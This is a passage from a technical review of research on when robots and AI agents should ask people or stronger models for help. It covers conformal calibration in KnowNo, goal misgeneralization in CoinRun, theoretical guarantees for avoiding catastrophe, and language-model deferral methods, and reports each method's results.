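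With KnowNo, the designer chooses a success rate and labelled examples determine the cut-off. This is an advantage over setting a gap by hand, because nobody knows in advance what success rate a gap of 0.2 will give, and the rate may change with another model. The advantage comes from calibration, so a designer could also get it by calibrating a gap threshold on labelled examples.

### What the guarantee covers

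KnowNo guarantees that the set will contain the right option at least as often as the target requires. If the person picks that option and the robot carries it out properly, the robot will complete the task at least that often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task. The robot can still act on a wrong option without asking for help when that is the only option left in the set, but the target limits how often this happens.

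The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because poor scores lower the cut-off and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The planner still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

However, the guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so the old cut-off loses its guarantee if the robot moves to a different kitchen with different ambiguities. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's description of its surroundings is accurate and that people answer correctly. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios for each calibration, and labelling them took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

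The main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same scores without calibration. It adds options, starting with the highest-scoring one, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The researchers adjusted that threshold so that both methods produced correct plans equally often, then tested them on real robots.

| Task | Method | Tasks completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|
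| Sorting food on a table | No help | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food on a table | Simple Set | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food on a table | KnowNo | 74% | 58% |
| Moving objects in a kitchen | No help | 51% | 0% |
| Moving objects in a kitchen | Simple Set | 75% | 81% |
| Moving objects in a kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |

Asking greatly increased success, and calibration removed about a sixth to a fifth of the questions, but the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials of the sorting task. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so even a robot with a perfect model of the world would have had to ask about some of them. The baselines did not include a top-two gap, so these results do not show how a well-tuned closeness rule would have done.

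### Asking too late in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent in conditions that differed from its training. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, but it could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run to the right, so it often jumped over the coin and carried on to the wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions.

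The teacher was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, it took the teacher's action for one step but did not learn from the answer. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. Each experiment ran on 1,000 levels.

They compared five rules based on the scores that the agent's network gives to its possible actions. The network first produces raw scores, called logits, and then converts them into probabilities. The agent asked when one of these conditions held:

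- its most probable action had a low probability
- its highest logit was low
- the action it had picked had a low probability
- the action it had picked had a low logit
- its probabilities were spread widely over the actions, as measured by entropy

With two actions, the first rule is equivalent to one based on the gap between the top two probabilities, since that gap is twice the higher probability minus 1. With more actions, the gap is usually small when the highest probability is low, but not always.

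The researchers set each threshold using the agent's behaviour in training. At the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asked whenever its confidence was lower than it had been in 80% of training steps. The agent did better with any of the five rules than with no help, even when it asked very rarely, and the rules did not differ significantly at any given rate of asking.

With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help in about 20% of test steps, and the match was just as close at other percentiles. The agent was therefore about as confident overall in the new levels as it had been in training, even though it was heading for the wrong place.

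The agent asked most of its questions when it reached the wall at the far right and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, when an answer would have helped most. An agent that asks at random in 10% of steps gets about four answers in its first 40 steps, while one that waits until it reaches the wall may get none before passing the coin.

Random asking beat all five action-based rules. Two other rules used Deep SVDD, an anomaly-detection method that trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. The rule that applied it to the raw screen image did barely better than the five action-based rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The other rule applied it to the agent's internal representation of the screen and did about as well as random asking, but its requests for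 help had no apparent connection with the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask, to find out how much better the timing could be. Both did far better than every other method. The program given the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

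This is probably because the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. Running to the right always worked in training, so the agent did not need to detect the coin. A rule based only on the agent's action scores would then have no information about the one thing that has changed, whatever threshold it uses.

### The same rules in 19 environments

CoinRun might be unusually hard for rules based on action scores, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In each environment, the agent had trained on easier or more familiar versions of the test tasks. One method, Margin, has the agent ask for help when the probabilities of its two most likely actions are close.

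Each step under the teacher's control carried a penalty equal to a fraction α of the teacher's average reward per step. If the teacher earns 10 points over 50 steps, its average is 0.2, and with α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.1 per step. An agent that let the teacher do everything would keep 5 of the 10 points, or none with α = 1. The researchers scored each method over a range of values of α, so a method could not get the best score just by asking constantly.

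The agent could not practise with the teacher beforehand, so it was difficult to set thresholds. The researchers rehearsed on the training tasks, where a less trained version of the agent could ask the fully trained one for help, and kept the threshold that worked best. In most environments, choosing the threshold by its actual test performance would have made little difference.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random asking, with its probability set in the same rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Some of these wins may be due to chance, since 23 methods were compared and many had similar scores.

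Margin came close to the best achievable score in LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room through a gap in a strip of lava. Danesh and colleagues explain that the agent is confident on safe ground and uncertain near the edge, where a wrong step is fatal. Small differences between probabilities happened to coincide with high stakes in LavaGap, whereas Amir and colleagues had found that near-ties and high stakes rarely coincided in Pac-Man.

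Rules based on action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, which seems to contradict the CoinRun results. The results probably differ because the environments changed in different ways between training and testing. Many of the new environments changed the difficulty of the task, for example by using a larger maze, which can make an agent less sure of its next move, whereas moving the coin in CoinRun did not make the agent less sure.

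For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers estimated the best achievable score by training other programs directly on the test tasks, with the teacher present. In a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, a program given only the agent's action probabilities scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best threshold rule. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that no single measure of confidence captured, although the program had the unfair advantage of being trained on the test tasks. Programs that also received information about the agent's surroundings usually scored higher.

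### A guarantee based on distance

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes mathematically whether an agent can avoid disaster while asking for help less and less often. The agent starts with no knowledge and learns from a teacher's answers as it works. In each of T rounds, it meets a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the agent's overall chance of survival.

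The agent never observes the probabilities, so it cannot learn by trial and error which actions are dangerous. It sees only what the teacher does when asked. The aim is that, as T grows, the difference between the teacher's chance of survival and the agent's approaches zero, as does the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

The main assumption, called local generalization, is that an action the teacher chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, using the teacher's action for x′ in x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

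L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the change is at most 0.002.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the teacher is perfectly safe. For example, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the sections.

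With L = 1, the wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.000025. But over a million rounds the agent will make about 450,000 wrong guesses, which reduces its chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can succeed if the teacher's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a limited VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of complexity. With the VC dimension, the situations must also contain some randomness. A class of rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance" would qualify.

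The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and does the following in each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the teacher, whatever the situation. It then reduces the weights of the policies that would have chosen a different action.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up that policy's action.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the teacher chose that same action. If even this one is further away than a set distance, it asks the teacher and stores the answer.
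4. If the stored situation is close enough, it acts.

Chernova and Veloso's robots also asked for help when they were far from familiar states, but a demonstration of any action could make a state familiar. Here, only demonstrations of the action the agent is about to take count, so a nearby state where the teacher did something else does not make the current one familiar.

Random questions expose errors that the agent has no reason to suspect, which keeps the number of mistakes low, while the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Neither kind of question depends on whether the agent's options look equally good.

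Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proven upper limits are

share of rounds with questions: T^(−1/(4n+2))

loss in chance of survival: T^(−1/(2n+1))

With n = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 10% of rounds, and its chance of survival is about 0.01 below the teacher's. That gap comes from about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L.

The limits become much weaker when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With n = 10 and a million rounds, the formulas allow questions in 72% of rounds and a loss of 0.52. The limit on questions would not fall to 10% of rounds until the agent had completed 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better, but they guarantee little for a robot with a camera, because an image usually takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

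*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to tasks in which the agent's actions affect the situations it meets later. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot learn which is which from its own experience, so it needs a teacher. The researchers compared the agent's total reward with what the teacher would have earned from the same starting point. Under similar assumptions, they proved that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero, even when mistakes are permanent and the number of possible states is infinite.

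### Small language models that call larger ones

A language-model agent can ask a stronger model for help instead of a person. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and in a small grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. At each step, a small model reasons about the situation and then names one command. If the small model is too uncertain about the command, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the command instead.

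The best measure of uncertainty was what the researchers call perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its command. It is 0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5. This measure resembles a closeness rule, since a command has low probability when the model also considers other wordings or other commands plausible.

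The table gives the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model, for 400 tasks in ALFWorld and 200 in the grid. The number of requests is in brackets.

| Task and large model | Small model alone | Random requests | Requests based on perplexity | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% (1,487) | 80.8% (1,447) | 78.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% (1,141) | 79.0% (1,140) | 79.3% |
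| Grid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% (892) | 95.0% (697) | 99.0% |
| Grid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% (920) | 94.0% (803) | 92.5% |

In ALFWorld, the small model matched the large one while making about 15% as many calls to it as running the large model alone would require. Most of this gain came from receiving help at all, rather than from when the help came. With GPT-5.2, requesting help at random moments raised success by 8.7 percentage points, and using perplexity to choose the moments added another 3.8. The second gain is small enough to be chance in any one row of results, but it appears in all four.

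Perplexity predicted mistakes moderately well. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 of the small model's steps as right or wrong. When a wrong step was randomly paired with a right one, the wrong step had the higher perplexity 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, as in CoinRun, many requests came late. In ALFWorld they were concentrated in the later steps of failing attempts, when the small model had already gone far in the wrong direction.

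Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, found much weaker support for using closeness to decide when to ask for help. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters chose software tools and filled in their settings, and could pass any step to a 7-billion-parameter version. A program called StepGate estimated the chance that the small model's choice was wrong. It used the model's token probabilities, including the gap between the two most likely tool names, and other signs such as whether repeated attempts agreed and whether the settings had the right format.

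In a test of 52 single-step tasks, the small model alone succeeded in 67.3%. StepGate raised this to 82.7% by requesting help on 30.8% of steps, while random requests at the same rate gave 74.7%. In 100 longer tasks, with help requested on 30% of steps, success rose from 48% to 69% with StepGate and to 60% with random requests. StepGate's 9-point advantage over random requests in the longer tasks was not statistically significant.

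The token probabilities alone barely predicted failure. A wrong choice looked more uncertain than a right one only 56.5% of the time, compared with 82.9% when StepGate used all its information. It is unclear which of the other signs accounted for the improvement, because the test was small and StepGate did equally well without the repeated attempts or without the format checks.

Requesting help when the small model is likely to fail doesn't always improve the result, because the larger model can fail too. The benefit also depends on how much better the larger model is. When Younesi replaced the small model with a 3-billion-parameter model that already succeeded in 88.5% of tasks, passing about half the steps to the larger model raised success to only 90.4%. Random requests did about as well, at 90.8%.

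### Do language models respond to the cost of a question?

Many language-model agents can also decide in words whether to ask, without any threshold. *LHAW* (2026) tested whether an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 would consider the value of a person's time when working on tasks with missing information. When its instructions described the person as a supervisor waiting for questions, the agent reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks. When they described a busy executive, it reached 56%, but each question produced about 1.4 times as much progress. The agent was thus more selective about asking when the description implied that questions would take up valuable time.

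Stating the penalty for asking as a number worked less well. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), language models had to decide how to respond to a robot's failure, either alone or after asking a person one question. Without asking, four of the models did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer. After asking, they were right in 70–81% of cases. Given that improvement, they should have asked whenever the penalty was below about 5.3 points.

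None of the models changed how often they asked when the penalty for asking changed. Qwen asked every time, even at a penalty of 10, where it lost 4.6 to 6.3 points more than a policy that stopped asking once the penalty outweighed the benefit. Cosmos asked in 11% to 89% of cases, depending on the wording of its instructions but not on the penalty.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculates the value of advice for questions about what the user wants, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks only if the result is positive. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on all four tasks, with no threshold to tune. Its largest advantage, 1.36 points of net benefit, came when questions placed a high burden on the user.
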